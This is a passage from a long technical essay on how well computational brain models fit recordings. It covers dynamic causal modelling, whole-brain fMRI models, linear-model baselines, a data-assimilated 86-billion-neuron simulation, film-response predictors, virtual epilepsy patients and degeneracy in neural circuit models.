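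$$\ln p(\text{data} \mid \text{model}) \approx \text{accuracy} - \text{complexity}.$$

Accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Complexity is how far the parameters had to move from the prior, and how precisely they had to be set, to achieve that fit. *Comparing Dynamic Causal Models using AIC, BIC and Free Energy* (Penny, 2012) found in simulations that free energy picked the right model more reliably than the simpler AIC and BIC.

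Suppose the strength of the feedback connection has a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and fitting gives an estimate of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model with feedback fits at least as well as the model without it, because the strength can be set to 0. But the evidence for the model without feedback, relative to the model with it, is the probability density at 0 after fitting divided by the density at 0 before fitting. This ratio is $5e^{-0.5} \approx 3$, which favours the model without feedback by three to one. If the estimate had been 0.6, with the same standard deviation, the ratio would have been $5e^{-4.5} \approx 0.06$, or about 18 to one in favour of feedback.

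Critics object that the method compares only the models that the researcher supplies. Five regions have 20 possible one-way connections, each present or absent, which gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible networks. The best of four or five of these may be far from the best overall. The critics also questioned the selection procedure and how well the method had been validated. The dispute became heated. Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) titled their reply *Model selection and gobbledygook*, and Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues (2013) answered in the same volume of the journal with *Response to commentaries on our paper*.

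Defenders of the method have a partial answer to the problem of too many possible models. *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* notes that researchers now commonly compare hundreds of models. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, examine a shortcut that makes much larger searches possible. The researcher fits only the full model, with every connection, and calculates the evidence for each smaller model from that one fit, much as in the example above. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, suggest comparing families of models, such as all those with feedback against all those without it, because choosing a single best model becomes unreliable when there are many candidates.

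This addresses missing combinations of connections, but not missing regions or wrong equations for the neurons. If the full model has either of those faults, so do all the smaller models, and the comparison will still select one of them as the best.

Thomas (2023), in *Evaluation of dynamic causal modelling and Bayesian model selection using simulations*, tested how well the method works when its equations don't match the circuit that produced the data. He varied one of six parameters at a time in simulated circuits and used the model evidence to identify which one had changed. When the data came from the simplified, linear equations that the method assumes, the right parameter was always among the top candidates, though some were impossible to tell apart. The method identified none of the six when the data came from a network of 1,500 spiking neurons, built to resemble the Jansen-Rit model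 as closely as possible. Thomas tested only one version of dynamic causal modelling and gave it no useful prior information, so other versions may do better.

### Seizures and unexpected sounds

Ranking models doesn't show whether the best one resembles the recordings. In *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test for this resemblance. They run a model thousands of times with different parameters and measure how far each real recording is from the most similar simulations. If real recordings are much farther away than new simulations are, the model doesn't cover the data. They then rerun the model with the parameters of those similar simulations to check that the resemblance wasn't due to chance.

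They first applied the method to the Epileptor, a widely used model of seizures, and to recordings from electrodes implanted in 56 people with epilepsy. They used one seizure per person, from 5 seconds before its onset to 25 seconds after, and held out 30% of the patients for testing. When they compressed each waveform to 64 numbers with a standard statistical method, the two tests gave p-values of 0.76 and 0.58, showing no sign of a mismatch. When they instead compared 15 features chosen to describe a seizure, such as the change at its onset and its slow waves, both p-values fell to about 0.0005, the lowest the procedure could give.

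The Epileptor model failed to reproduce the main features of a seizure, but this could not be seen in the compressed waveforms. The same model had looked excellent on simulated seizures, where one of its three free parameters could be recovered with an $R^2$ of 0.95. The failure was found in a version with a single source and narrow parameter ranges, and a less restricted Epileptor might do better.

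The second test used scalp EEG from 40 healthy people who heard a repeated sound with an occasional different one. Cai and colleagues compared the averaged responses with 4,000 simulations of an auditory network made of five neural masses. They tested 39 features of the response, including the height and timing of its peaks, and found no sign of a mismatch (p-values of 0.24 and 0.66). Other summaries of the waveform showed none either. But the test group had only 12 people, so the comparison could have missed a moderate mismatch. They also could not recover one of the model's five free parameters, the strength of the deep pyramidal cells, even from simulated responses, so a match with the EEG gives no useful information about its value.

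## How closely do models of the whole human brain fit recordings?

Researchers usually model an entire human brain by connecting dozens or hundreds of neural masses, one for each region. They compare the model's output mostly with functional MRI recordings, because functional MRI covers the whole brain at good spatial resolution. The BOLD signal it measures is too slow to show spikes, so these comparisons test only slow changes in the average activity of regions.

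### The standard recipe

The modeller starts with an atlas that divides the brain into regions. Diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves along nerve fibres, gives an estimate of how strongly each pair of regions is connected. The modeller puts a neural mass in each region, links the masses according to these estimates, and adds noise. A forward model of blood flow then turns the simulated activity into a BOLD signal, and a search adjusts the free parameters until the simulated signals are statistically similar to the recorded ones. The main software for this work is The Virtual Brain, a platform that combines simulation tools with brain atlases and datasets.

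Kong, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory-motor cortices shape functional connectivity dynamics in the human brain*, used a model with 68 cortical regions. Leaving out a constant, the input to region $i$ is

$$x_i = w_i S_i + G\sum_j C_{ij} S_j + I_i.$$

Here $S_i$ is the activity of region $i$, $C_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection with region $j$, and $G$ scales all the long-range connections together. Region $i$ also excites itself with strength $w_i$, receives outside input $I_i$ and has noise of size $\sigma_i$. If $w$, $I$ and $\sigma$ could take any value in each region, the model would have $3 \times 68 + 1 = 205$ free parameters. Kong and colleagues instead calculated $w$, $I$ and $\sigma$ from two maps of the cortex, one of its myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres) and one of how its activity is organised, which left ten numbers to fit.

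The wiring map is a weak point in all such models. Diffusion MRI can't show which way a connection runs, and it misses many of the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. In *Relating Structure and Function in the Human Brain*, Messé, Rudrauf and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of these missing fibres. The connectivity in their best model correlated with the recorded connectivity at 0.59 for pairs of regions in the same hemisphere but only 0.16 for pairs in opposite hemispheres. When they linked each region to its mirror image in the other hemisphere, giving every link the same arbitrary strength, the correlation for pairs in opposite hemispheres rose to 0.62 and the overall correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.61. No change they made to the model's equations helped as much.

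### Two scores for functional connectivity

As with spontaneous EEG rhythms, nobody can expect a model to match the timing of activity in a resting brain, so modellers compare functional connectivity, the table of correlations between the activity of each pair of regions. With 68 regions there are 2,278 pairs, and the usual score is the correlation between their simulated and recorded values.

This score uses connectivity averaged over the whole scan, although the correlations between regions change from minute to minute. To capture these changes, Kong and colleagues calculated functional connectivity for each of 1,118 overlapping windows of about a minute. They correlated each window's table of correlations between regions with every other window's. If the brain keeps returning to a few patterns, some pairs of windows match closely and others hardly at all.

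The second score compares the distribution of these window-to-window correlations in the model and the brain. If $F(c)$ is the fraction of pairs of windows that correlate at $c$ or less, the score is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_c \left| F_{\text{brain}}(c) - F_{\text{model}}(c) \right|.$$

Suppose 50% of window pairs from the brain correlate at 0.4 or less, compared with 62% from the model. If the gap is no larger at any other correlation value, the distance is 0.12. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions that don't overlap have a distance of 1. Shuffling the order of the windows doesn't change the distance, so a model could produce the right patterns in the wrong order and still score perfectly.

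Kong and colleagues fitted their model to scans of 351 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, used another 350 people to choose between versions, and tested it on a further 351. On the test group, the correlation was 0.66 and the distance 0.12. When they fitted only the averaged connectivity, the correlation rose to 0.73, but the distance rose to 0.88 because the model's connectivity hardly changed over time in the way the brain's does. The version with 205 free parameters also matched the test group's averaged connectivity but not how connectivity changed over time.

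### Typical values

Raw wiring alone is a natural baseline for the correlation score, because strongly connected regions tend to be active together. The table shows how much the models improve on this baseline. The figures for a psychiatric dataset and for individuals in the Human Connectome Project come from *Exploring global and local processes underlying alterations in resting-state functional connectivity*. Those for tumour patients come from *Modeling Brain Dynamics in Brain Tumor Patients Using the Virtual Brain*, and those for Alzheimer's patients from *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease*.

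| Recordings | Wiring alone | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 351 people (Kong and colleagues) | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Average subject (Messé and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| The same, with mirror-image links added | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Individuals (Messé and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Individuals, healthy controls in a psychiatric dataset | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Individuals, Human Connectome Project | Substantially lower than the model | 0.43 |
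| Individuals, tumour patients and controls | | 0.33 |
| Individuals, 30 Alzheimer's patients | Lower than the model in every patient | 0.45 |

The models fit the recordings better than the wiring alone does, but they fit individuals much less well than group averages. A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to 44% of the variance across pairs of regions, and one of 0.33 to 11%. Averaging removes both noise and individual differences, so a good fit to a group average is little evidence that a model could reproduce a particular brain. Among the tumour patients and controls, the model tended to fit best for people whose wiring resembled their functional connectivity.

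The ceiling on a model's score depends on how closely a person's connectivity on one day matches their connectivity on another. *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data* gives a rough estimate, though it used light shone through the skull instead of MRI to measure blood oxygen, and the people were solving reasoning problems. Across 26 people, each person's connectivity in two sessions correlated at 0.70 to 0.74 on average. If the same ceiling applied to the healthy controls in the table, the model's score of 0.33 would be about a quarter of the way from the wiring's score to the ceiling.

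For the group average, the two sessions correlated at 0.97. The average connectivity of one group of 351 people would therefore probably match the next group much better than the model of Kong and colleagues, which reached 0.66. The model is still useful because, unlike the average, it shows how the pattern could arise from wiring and local circuits.

Changes in connectivity over time are harder to measure reliably in one person. Fang and Marxen (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of dynamic functional connectivity parameters for a two-state model*, found two recurring patterns that looked much the same from session to session. But the share of time a person spent in each pattern had a reliability of only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, even with 15 minutes of data. The average length of each stay in a pattern was much less reliable. A model of an individual may therefore fail to match these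 measurements because the scan was unrepresentative.

An emulation of a particular person would also have to fit that person better than it fits others. *Identification of modulated whole-brain dynamical models from nonstationary electrophysiological data* reports a related test with EEG. Connection weights correlated at 0.77 between models fitted to two halves of one person's recordings, and at 0.62 between models of different people. The weights therefore capture something individual, but most of what they capture is common to everyone.

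### Linear models predict resting activity best

Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023), in *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*, tested how well models predict the recorded signal itself, one sample ahead. They used resting fMRI from 700 people, with 116 regions and a scan every 0.72 seconds, and recordings from electrodes implanted in 122 people. Their simplest model predicts the change in every region as a weighted sum of the current activity of all regions:

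$$\mathbf{y}(t) - \mathbf{y}(t-1) = W\,\mathbf{y}(t-1) + \mathbf{e}(t).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the regions' activity, $W$ is a table of weights and $\mathbf{e}$ is the part the model can't predict. A nonlinear model could include effects that level off or appear only above a threshold, as they do in real neurons. In principle, that should make it more accurate.

Linear models, some of which used additional past samples, gave the best predictions on held-out data from the same person, ahead of neural mass models and several kinds of artificial neural network. In most comparisons, they were also at least ten times faster to fit than nonlinear models. For the implanted electrodes, the best linear models used about 100 past samples, or 0.2 seconds of data.

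These results also show why a baseline matters. One neural network explained a median of over 97% of the variance in the electrode recordings, but repeating the last value did just as well because successive samples were only 2 milliseconds apart. On fMRI, the same kind of network explained about 14% of the variance, less than repeating the last value did.

Single neurons are nonlinear, so Nozari and colleagues looked for reasons why their nonlinearity disappears. One reason is averaging over many cells. They simulated pairs of signals in which the second was an S-shaped function of the first, then averaged several independent pairs. With about five pairs, the relationship between the averages was already close to a straight line. This happens because averages of many independent quantities are approximately normally distributed (the central limit theorem), and when two quantities are jointly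 normal, the best prediction of one from the other is linear. With simulated spiking neurons, the effect required averaging between 100 and 10,000 cells, fewer than a cubic millimetre of cortex contains.

The slow blood response also averages activity over time, and measurement noise blurs any curve that remains. Scans also provide too little data. Covering 40 regions with a grid of only two points per dimension takes $2^{40}$ samples, about a trillion, while a 15-minute scan provides 1,200.

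Some of the neural networks could have reproduced the linear model exactly with suitable weights, so their lower scores must come from imperfect training or too little data. Better training might reverse the ranking. Nozari and colleagues could rule this out only in the simplest cases, such as predicting one region from one other in fMRI, where they could calculate the best possible predictor of any kind and a linear one matched it. The errors of all their models also contained some structure that a better model could use.

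### Responses to the linear result

Other researchers have found signs of nonlinearity in the same kind of data. In *Dynamical models reveal anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) fitted nonlinear models with 200 regions to resting scans of 510 people. Many of the fitted models had several stable states, or cycles that repeat indefinitely, neither of which a linear model driven by noise can have. The stable states corresponded to well-known brain networks and were similar when Chen and colleagues fitted models to a second session from the same person.

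However, stable states in a fitted model don't show that it predicts better than a linear model. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier study that used an artificial neural network for each region and found only one stable state, at the average.

Which model fits best also depends on the score. Messé and colleagues found in 2014 that a simple linear model matched averaged functional connectivity better than more complex ones. According to the review *Dynamic sensitivity analysis*, linear models fall short on how connectivity changes over time, while nonlinear ones can reproduce it. But some apparent switching between brain states may not need a nonlinear mechanism. Chen and colleagues cite a paper in which random noise with the right averaged connectivity and power spectrum produced much the same recurring patterns as real scans.

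*Nonlinear Dynamical Modeling of Human Intracranial Brain Activity with Flexible Inference* (2025) reports that a nonlinear model outperformed a linear one on recordings from implanted electrodes in all ten people tested. The model predicted the signal's power, which is already a nonlinear measure because it depends on the square of the voltage. The model's hidden state also changes linearly from one step to the next, and only the relation between that state and the recording is nonlinear, so the finding is compatible with linear large-scale dynamics. *Accurate EEG-based linear state-space model of cortical dynamics* (2025) extends the linear result beyond rest, to scalp EEG recorded while people's limbs were moved for them.

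The main consequence for emulation is that biological detail adds almost nothing to a model's score when the test is next-step prediction of BOLD signals. A table of weights that doesn't represent neurons can predict better than a neural mass model, and would presumably be hard to beat even with a model of every cell. Whether prediction is the right standard for such models is a separate dispute.

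### A model with 86 billion neurons

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the most ambitious attempt to go beyond neural masses. The model had 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain activity took 65 to 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired.

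The team based the model on scans of one of its own members. They divided the brain into about 24,000 small volumes and gave each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter, which put almost 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum and about 16 billion in the cortex. They used diffusion MRI to set how likely neurons in one volume were to connect to those in another, and the program drew the individual connections at random. The model has about the right number of neurons but no synapse-level connectome, so it is not a minimal brain emulation. Lu and colleagues note that it also lacks other features, including delays between neurons and the changes in synapses that underlie learning. A cortical neuron in the model has about 1,000 synapses, whereas a real one can have 10,000.

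The simulated BOLD signals correlated with the person's resting scan at 0.93, averaged over the brain. This is far higher than any score in the earlier table, but it compares the signals moment by moment, whereas the earlier scores compare tables of connectivity. Such a match should be impossible for spontaneous activity, but the team achieved it by using the recording to steer the model while it ran.

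### Data assimilation

The steering method, data assimilation, comes from fields such as weather forecasting. The model predicts the next measurement, the program compares the prediction with what the instrument recorded, and it then corrects the model before the next step. In its simplest form, the correction is

$$m(t) = \hat{m}(t) + K\,[\,y(t) - \hat{m}(t)\,],$$

where $\hat{m}(t)$ is the model's prediction, $y(t)$ is the measurement, and $K$ sets how far the correction goes. Weather services do this to find the best starting point for a forecast. They then judge the forecast by weather that the model hasn't yet seen.

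A toy example shows how little the match after correction can mean. Suppose the recording is pure noise, with each value independent of all the others, and the "model" predicts that nothing will change, so $\hat{m}(t) = m(t-1)$. With $K = 0.8$, the corrected values correlate with the recording at

$$\sqrt{1 - (1-K)^2} = \sqrt{0.96} \approx 0.98.$$

Yet the correlation between the model's predictions and the next measurement is zero. The 0.98 comes entirely from data the program had already fed into the model.

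Lu and colleagues used a more elaborate method that corrects the strengths of synapses instead of the signal itself. Because 86 billion neurons have far too many synapses to adjust separately, all neurons of the same type in the same small volume shared a few adjustable settings. The team estimated these settings with a network of 200 million neurons, then used them to set up the full network. The simulated signal lagged behind the recording, so the team shifted it by two scans, which gave the highest average correlation. As a result, each simulated value was compared with a measurement that had already influenced the model. The correlation of 0.93 shows that the model is flexible enough to follow the recording. To test whether it can forecast the signal, the team would have to stop the corrections and measure how long the simulation stayed close to the recording.

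In a second, more demanding experiment, the same person looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were, in 30 trials. This time the program steered only the part of the cortex that first receives visual input, where the correlation reached 0.98. The rest of the model kept its settings from the resting scan and received the signal through its connections. The average correlation over the brain was 0.53, ranging from 0.35 in the brainstem to 0.79 in the cerebellum. The correlation was higher in regions with more connections to the steered area, as expected if the connections carried the signal.

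This tests whether activity spreads realistically through the model, but it is not a forecast, because the recording drove the input region throughout the task. Activity in regions all over the brain tends to rise and fall together when pictures appear at regular times, so a suitable baseline would be to copy the visual region's signal to every other region and calculate the same correlation. Only the model's improvement over this baseline is evidence for its wiring.

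More recent large simulations have modeled smaller brains. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Fudan model has about 8,600 times as many neurons, but only about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with about 2,600 in the mouse simulation.

### Predicting responses to films

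Another group of models leaves out neurons and wiring and learns to predict the brain's response to what a person sees and hears. The Algonauts Project runs a public competition for these models. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) describes that year's task. Four people had watched nearly 80 hours of film and television in a scanner. Entrants received 65 hours of the data, mostly from the series *Friends*, and had to predict activity in 1,000 brain regions. An easier test used a season of *Friends* that was not in the training data, but scores on six unfamiliar films determined the winner. The score was the correlation between predicted and recorded signals, averaged over all regions and people (*Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies*, 2025).

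Testing on new films was a good choice, because a model that had learned only how these four people respond to *Friends* would do badly on the films. In 2026, Meta announced TRIBE v2, a successor to its award-winning entry. The company trained it on scans of more than 700 people who saw or heard videos, images, podcasts and text. It can predict the responses of people whose scans were not in its training data.

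Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, tested how much complexity such predictions need. They retrained the TRIBE v2 design and seven other models under the same conditions, on three datasets, and tested them on people who were absent from the training data. Three of the models saw only the film. The other five also received the person's last eight scans. The simplest of those five was again linear:

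$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_t = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{8} A_\ell\,\mathbf{y}_{t-\ell} + B\,\mathbf{x}_t.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ describes the film at time $t$, using features from large pretrained networks for video, sound and language. The matrices $A_\ell$ hold the weights for the person's recent activity, $B$ holds the weights for the film, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. To predict several scans ahead, the model uses its own predictions in place of missing measurements.

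When this linear model received new measurements at least every four scans, it beat all three film-only models on every dataset. A version without the film did almost as well, so most of the accuracy came from the person's own recent activity. With longer gaps between measurements, the film became more useful. The linear model also generally beat nonlinear models that received the same information, including two with the same number of parameters. Among the film-only models, the nonlinear ones sometimes did better. One of them, MIRAGE, roughly matched a linear model on one dataset and clearly beat it on the other two.

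*Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) warns against concluding from the linear formula that the brain's response to a film is linear, because the networks that produce the film's features have already transformed the film nonlinearly. For example, getting from pixels to "a face is present" takes nonlinear processing, but a linear step can then predict activity in a face-sensitive region.

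Zhao and colleagues also showed that the blood response itself can raise a model's score. They simulated a fixed set of linear neural circuits and changed only how quickly blood flow responded to their activity. Predictions generally stayed accurate for longer when the response was slower. Part of a high score for predicting the next few BOLD scans therefore comes from the slow response of blood vessels.

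Their test covered new people but hardly any new films. In two of the datasets, everyone had watched the same material, and in the third the overlap was about 90%. A model could therefore succeed by learning the typical response to each scene, and predictions were better in regions that respond similarly in different people. The average response of the training group would be a strict baseline for such a test. The Algonauts competition has the opposite limitation, because it tests models on new films but on the same four people they were trained on.

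### The Stanford project and the meanings of "digital twin"

The Stanford project described earlier plans to record about 140 hours of brain activity per person, almost twice what the Algonauts participants watched. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten campaigns, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, people watch scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The team will record them with a powerful 7-tesla MRI scanner and, separately, with wearable MEG sensors. Because the two methods never record the same moment of brain activity, the model will have to combine responses to similar scenes from different sessions.

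The validation plan includes testing the model on held-out conditions and other groups' data, and comparing it with simpler baselines. If those baselines include linear models and a prediction that just repeats the last value, the plan will meet the main objections in this section.

The project's boldest idea is that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, as well as the person's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either recording, comparable to what electrodes inside the brain could show. The two methods complement each other, because one is good at measuring where activity occurs and the other at measuring when. But many patterns of cell activity produce the same readings in both, so any extra detail would have to come from regularities the model has learned or assumed. Checking that detail would require recordings from implanted electrodes.

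The Transmitter calls the planned model a digital twin, but people use the phrase for very different things. In the strongest sense, which IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains* (2026) adopts, a digital twin would be an emulation of one individual's brain that keeps its ability to learn and adapt. None of the models in this section is close to this, and the Fudan model, though based on one person, can't learn.

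In a weaker sense, a digital twin is a network trained to give the same responses as a recorded brain. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* uses the phrase this way for a model of mouse visual cortex. The Stanford model would also be a twin in this sense. TRIBE v2 and the Algonauts entries are trained to reproduce recorded responses too, although their makers use the terms "digital model" and "encoding models". A model that predicts the response of a typical new person is not a twin of any particular person.

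Doctors use the phrase in a third sense, to mean a model that is based on a patient's own anatomy and is accurate enough to help with one decision.

### Virtual patients for epilepsy surgery

About one in three people with epilepsy don't respond to drugs. Surgery can help some of them, but the surgeon has to know where the seizures start. The Virtual Epileptic Patient, developed at Aix-Marseille University, is a whole-brain model meant to find this area. It is built in the standard way, with the patient's own wiring from diffusion MRI and an Epileptor in each region. Researchers then fit the model statistically to seizures recorded with implanted electrodes to estimate how prone each region is to start one. Doctors can also try out an operation by removing regions or connections from the model. *Optimization of surgical intervention outside the epileptogenic zone* (An, Bartolomei and colleagues,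 2019) used The Virtual Brain to look for places to cut when the seizures start in tissue that surgeons can't safely remove.

The review *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* describes a test of a model on the records of 53 patients. The model's precision was 0.6, meaning that 60% of the regions it identified were in the area doctors identified. Choosing regions at random would give a much lower precision, 0.05 if the area covers 8 of 160 regions. But the doctors' judgement is an imperfect standard, since surgery based on it sometimes fails. A region that only the model identified could be an error or one the doctors missed. The outcome of surgery is better evidence, and 25 of the 53 patients had an operation.

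Nobody knows for certain where a real patient's seizures start. Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, therefore created 30 simulated patients, based on data from real ones, in whom the starting area is known by design. As with surrogate data for single neurons, a method that works on these simulated patients may still fail on real brains. One reason for doubt is that the Epileptor, as described earlier, failed to reproduce the main features of recorded seizures. It may still locate a seizure's origin even if it gets the seizure's shape wrong.

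A prospective trial called EPINOV is testing the method. *Emerging personalized virtual brain models* gives its planned size as 356 patients. The model makes its estimate before anyone knows the outcome of the operation, so researchers cannot adjust it to fit the result. EPINOV is also one of the few tests of a human brain model in which success is measured by what happens to the patient.

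## Can a wrong model fit the recordings?

A model can match recorded activity closely and still have the wrong mechanism. The carbon-copy entry matched spike times without a neuron model, and many arrangements of sources produce the same EEG. Even in models made of realistic neurons, different mechanisms or parameter values can produce the same activity, which biologists call degeneracy. An emulation has to share the brain's internal dynamics as well as its outputs, so a good score is enough only if other evidence rules out the alternatives.

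### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The best-known demonstration uses a small group of neurons that drives stomach muscles in lobsters and crabs. These neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of cell fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. A pacemaker fires first and inhibits the other two, called LP and PY. When the inhibition wears off, LP rebounds with a burst, and PY follows.

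Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with different amounts of the various ion channels. The three synapses onto PY could have six different strengths and the other four could have five, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. They simulated every combination:

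$$5 \times 5 \times 6 \times 5^4 \times 6^3 = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

They then sorted the circuits by how closely their rhythms resembled the real one.

| Test | Circuits that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also within the range of 99 lobsters on all 15 timing features | 452,516 | 2.2% |

Almost 98% of the circuits failed the second test, but those that passed had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of the three neurons, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, had to be weak, as it is in the real animal.

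A stricter test gave a similar result. Prinz and colleagues picked three of the successful circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10% of them on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and the strengths of most synapses still varied over their full range. The choice of pacemaker narrowed, because the pacemaker largely sets the speed of the rhythm.

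The 15 features describe the timing of bursts and not the individual spikes within them, so comparing voltage traces would probably have separated some of these circuits. Prinz and colleagues also suggest testing whether the models can reproduce the other rhythms that the circuit produces when chemicals called neuromodulators change the properties of its cells. Fewer model circuits might pass both tests.

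### When the average of good models is a bad model

In many degenerate models, a change in one parameter can cancel a change in another. Suppose neuron A multiplies its input by $a$ and passes the result to neuron B through a synapse of strength $w$. B's response is then $aw$ times the input. An experimenter who records only B and measures a response of 6 times the input can't tell whether $(a, w)$ is $(1, 6)$, $(2, 3)$ or $(6, 1)$. Averaging the first and last pairs gives $(3.5, 3.5)$, which makes B's response 12.25 times the input, about twice the correct value.

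Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found the same effect in a realistic neuron. They built 2,000 models of a crab neuron with random amounts of five types of ion channel, and 164 of them fired exactly one spike per burst. A model with the average channel amounts of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. They then drew 500 more models from within one standard deviation of the average, and only 28% of those fired one spike per burst.

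This neuron needs enough sodium channels to start a second spike and enough of one type of potassium channel to reset the voltage after the first. A neuron that fires only once has too little of one or the other. On a plot of the two channel amounts, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm along each axis. Their average lies between the arms, where a neuron has enough of both to fire again.

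Modellers often work from averages because it is hard to measure every channel in one cell. They measure one channel in some animals and another in others, then combine the means. The risk that averaging fails would be greater for an emulation built from data pooled across many animals. Averaging doesn't always fail. The average model fired the right number of spikes per burst for neurons that fired two or more. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several channels in the same cell, since separate measurements can't show how the channels compensate for each other.

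### Neurons that nobody recorded

Degeneracy gets worse when the recording leaves out part of the circuit. For example, a circuit might have ten neurons in a row. A pulse enters the first, and each neuron is active for one time step before passing the pulse to the next. All ten also excite a readout neuron, which is therefore active for ten steps. An experimenter who records only the readout neuron, and only for eight steps, sees it switch on and stay on. A model with a single neuron that stays active by exciting itself fits this recording perfectly. But in the real circuit no neuron excites itself, and the activity stops after ten steps.

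Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested larger versions of these two mechanisms in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024). They simulated two networks that each kept a running total of an input signal. One was a line attractor, a network tuned to hold its activity at whatever level the input has pushed it to. The other was a chain that passed activity from one stage to the next. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a standard type of model to the recordings.

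Both fits were excellent, and both fitted models were line attractors. A common test for a line attractor takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest times over which activity in the model fades, and counts any score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so their slowest pattern of activity lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, whereas the real chain had no such slow pattern.

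The error arises because a chain needs many neurons to hold a memory for long, and a model with few neurons can do so only by feeding activity back to itself. Qian and colleagues showed mathematically that the fitted model adds a self-connection of strength 1 to the recorded neuron next to the gap as the unrecorded part of a simple chain grows. Several other fitting methods also found stable states or cycles that weren't there. Giving the models extra neurons to stand in for the unrecorded ones did not fix this.

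The mistake is mostly to find a line attractor that the real network lacks. When the real network was a line attractor, the fitted model was usually one too. Finding a line attractor in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence that the brain contains one. But researchers have used such models to argue that line attractors underlie decisions and aggression.

The effects of unrecorded neurons can also be mistaken for properties of the recorded ones. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) gives the example of a neuron that excites a second neuron and a hidden third, which inhibits the second. The second neuron becomes more active and then less so. It might do much the same without the third neuron, because a cell is harder to excite just after it has fired. The two explanations are difficult to tell apart using only recordings of the first two neurons.

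### False connections in complete recordings

Even if every neuron were recorded, a method could still infer connections that don't exist. If neuron C drives both A and B, then A and B will be correlated even if they are not connected. A good method should attribute that correlation to C. Das and Fiete (2020) tested whether methods for inferring connections from activity do this, using simulated rings of neurons with the same wiring pattern but different overall connection strengths. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), when the connections were strong, even sophisticated methods inferred connections between neurons that were correlated but unconnected. This happened even with unlimited data from every cell.

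The cause is a mismatch between the equations of the real network and those that the method assumes. A small example shows how a mismatch creates a false connection. Let $c$ be C's activity relative to its average, equally likely to be positive or negative, and suppose that A and B each respond with $c^2$. A method that assumes straight-line relationships tries to predict B from A and C:

$$B = \beta_A A + \beta_C C.$$

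The best fit is $\beta_A = 1$ and $\beta_C = 0$, because B always equals A, while $c$ and $c^2$ are uncorrelated. The fitted model therefore has a strong connection from A to B and none from C to B, which is the reverse of the truth. More data would only reduce the estimated uncertainty around these wrong values. No model of a brain has exactly the right equations, so some error of this kind is unavoidable.

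Das and Fiete propose recording the network while it is far from its usual state. *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (Fiete Lab, 2020) describes doing this by suppressing activity with a simple input, then measuring the activity that follows. With enough of this data, even plain correlations could estimate the wiring better than sophisticated methods do with ordinary recordings.

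Hidden variables inside a single neuron also make it hard to tell whether a model is correct. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron whose channel equations were known. It concludes that a model that recovers the hidden states of the channels has not necessarily recovered the rules by which those states change.

### Scores that cannot tell architectures apart

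Some scoring methods give two different models the same score even when the recordings could distinguish them. Suppose two neurons have activity $x$ and $y$, and a model has two units with activity $x + y$ and $x - y$. Many studies of the visual system score a model by linear regression, which predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of the model's units. Half the sum of the two units is $x$ and half their difference is $y$, so the model gets a perfect score even though it mixes two signals that the brain keeps separate.

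A second common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the units at once. If $X$ holds the model's responses to a set of images and $Y$ the brain's, both with their averages subtracted, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

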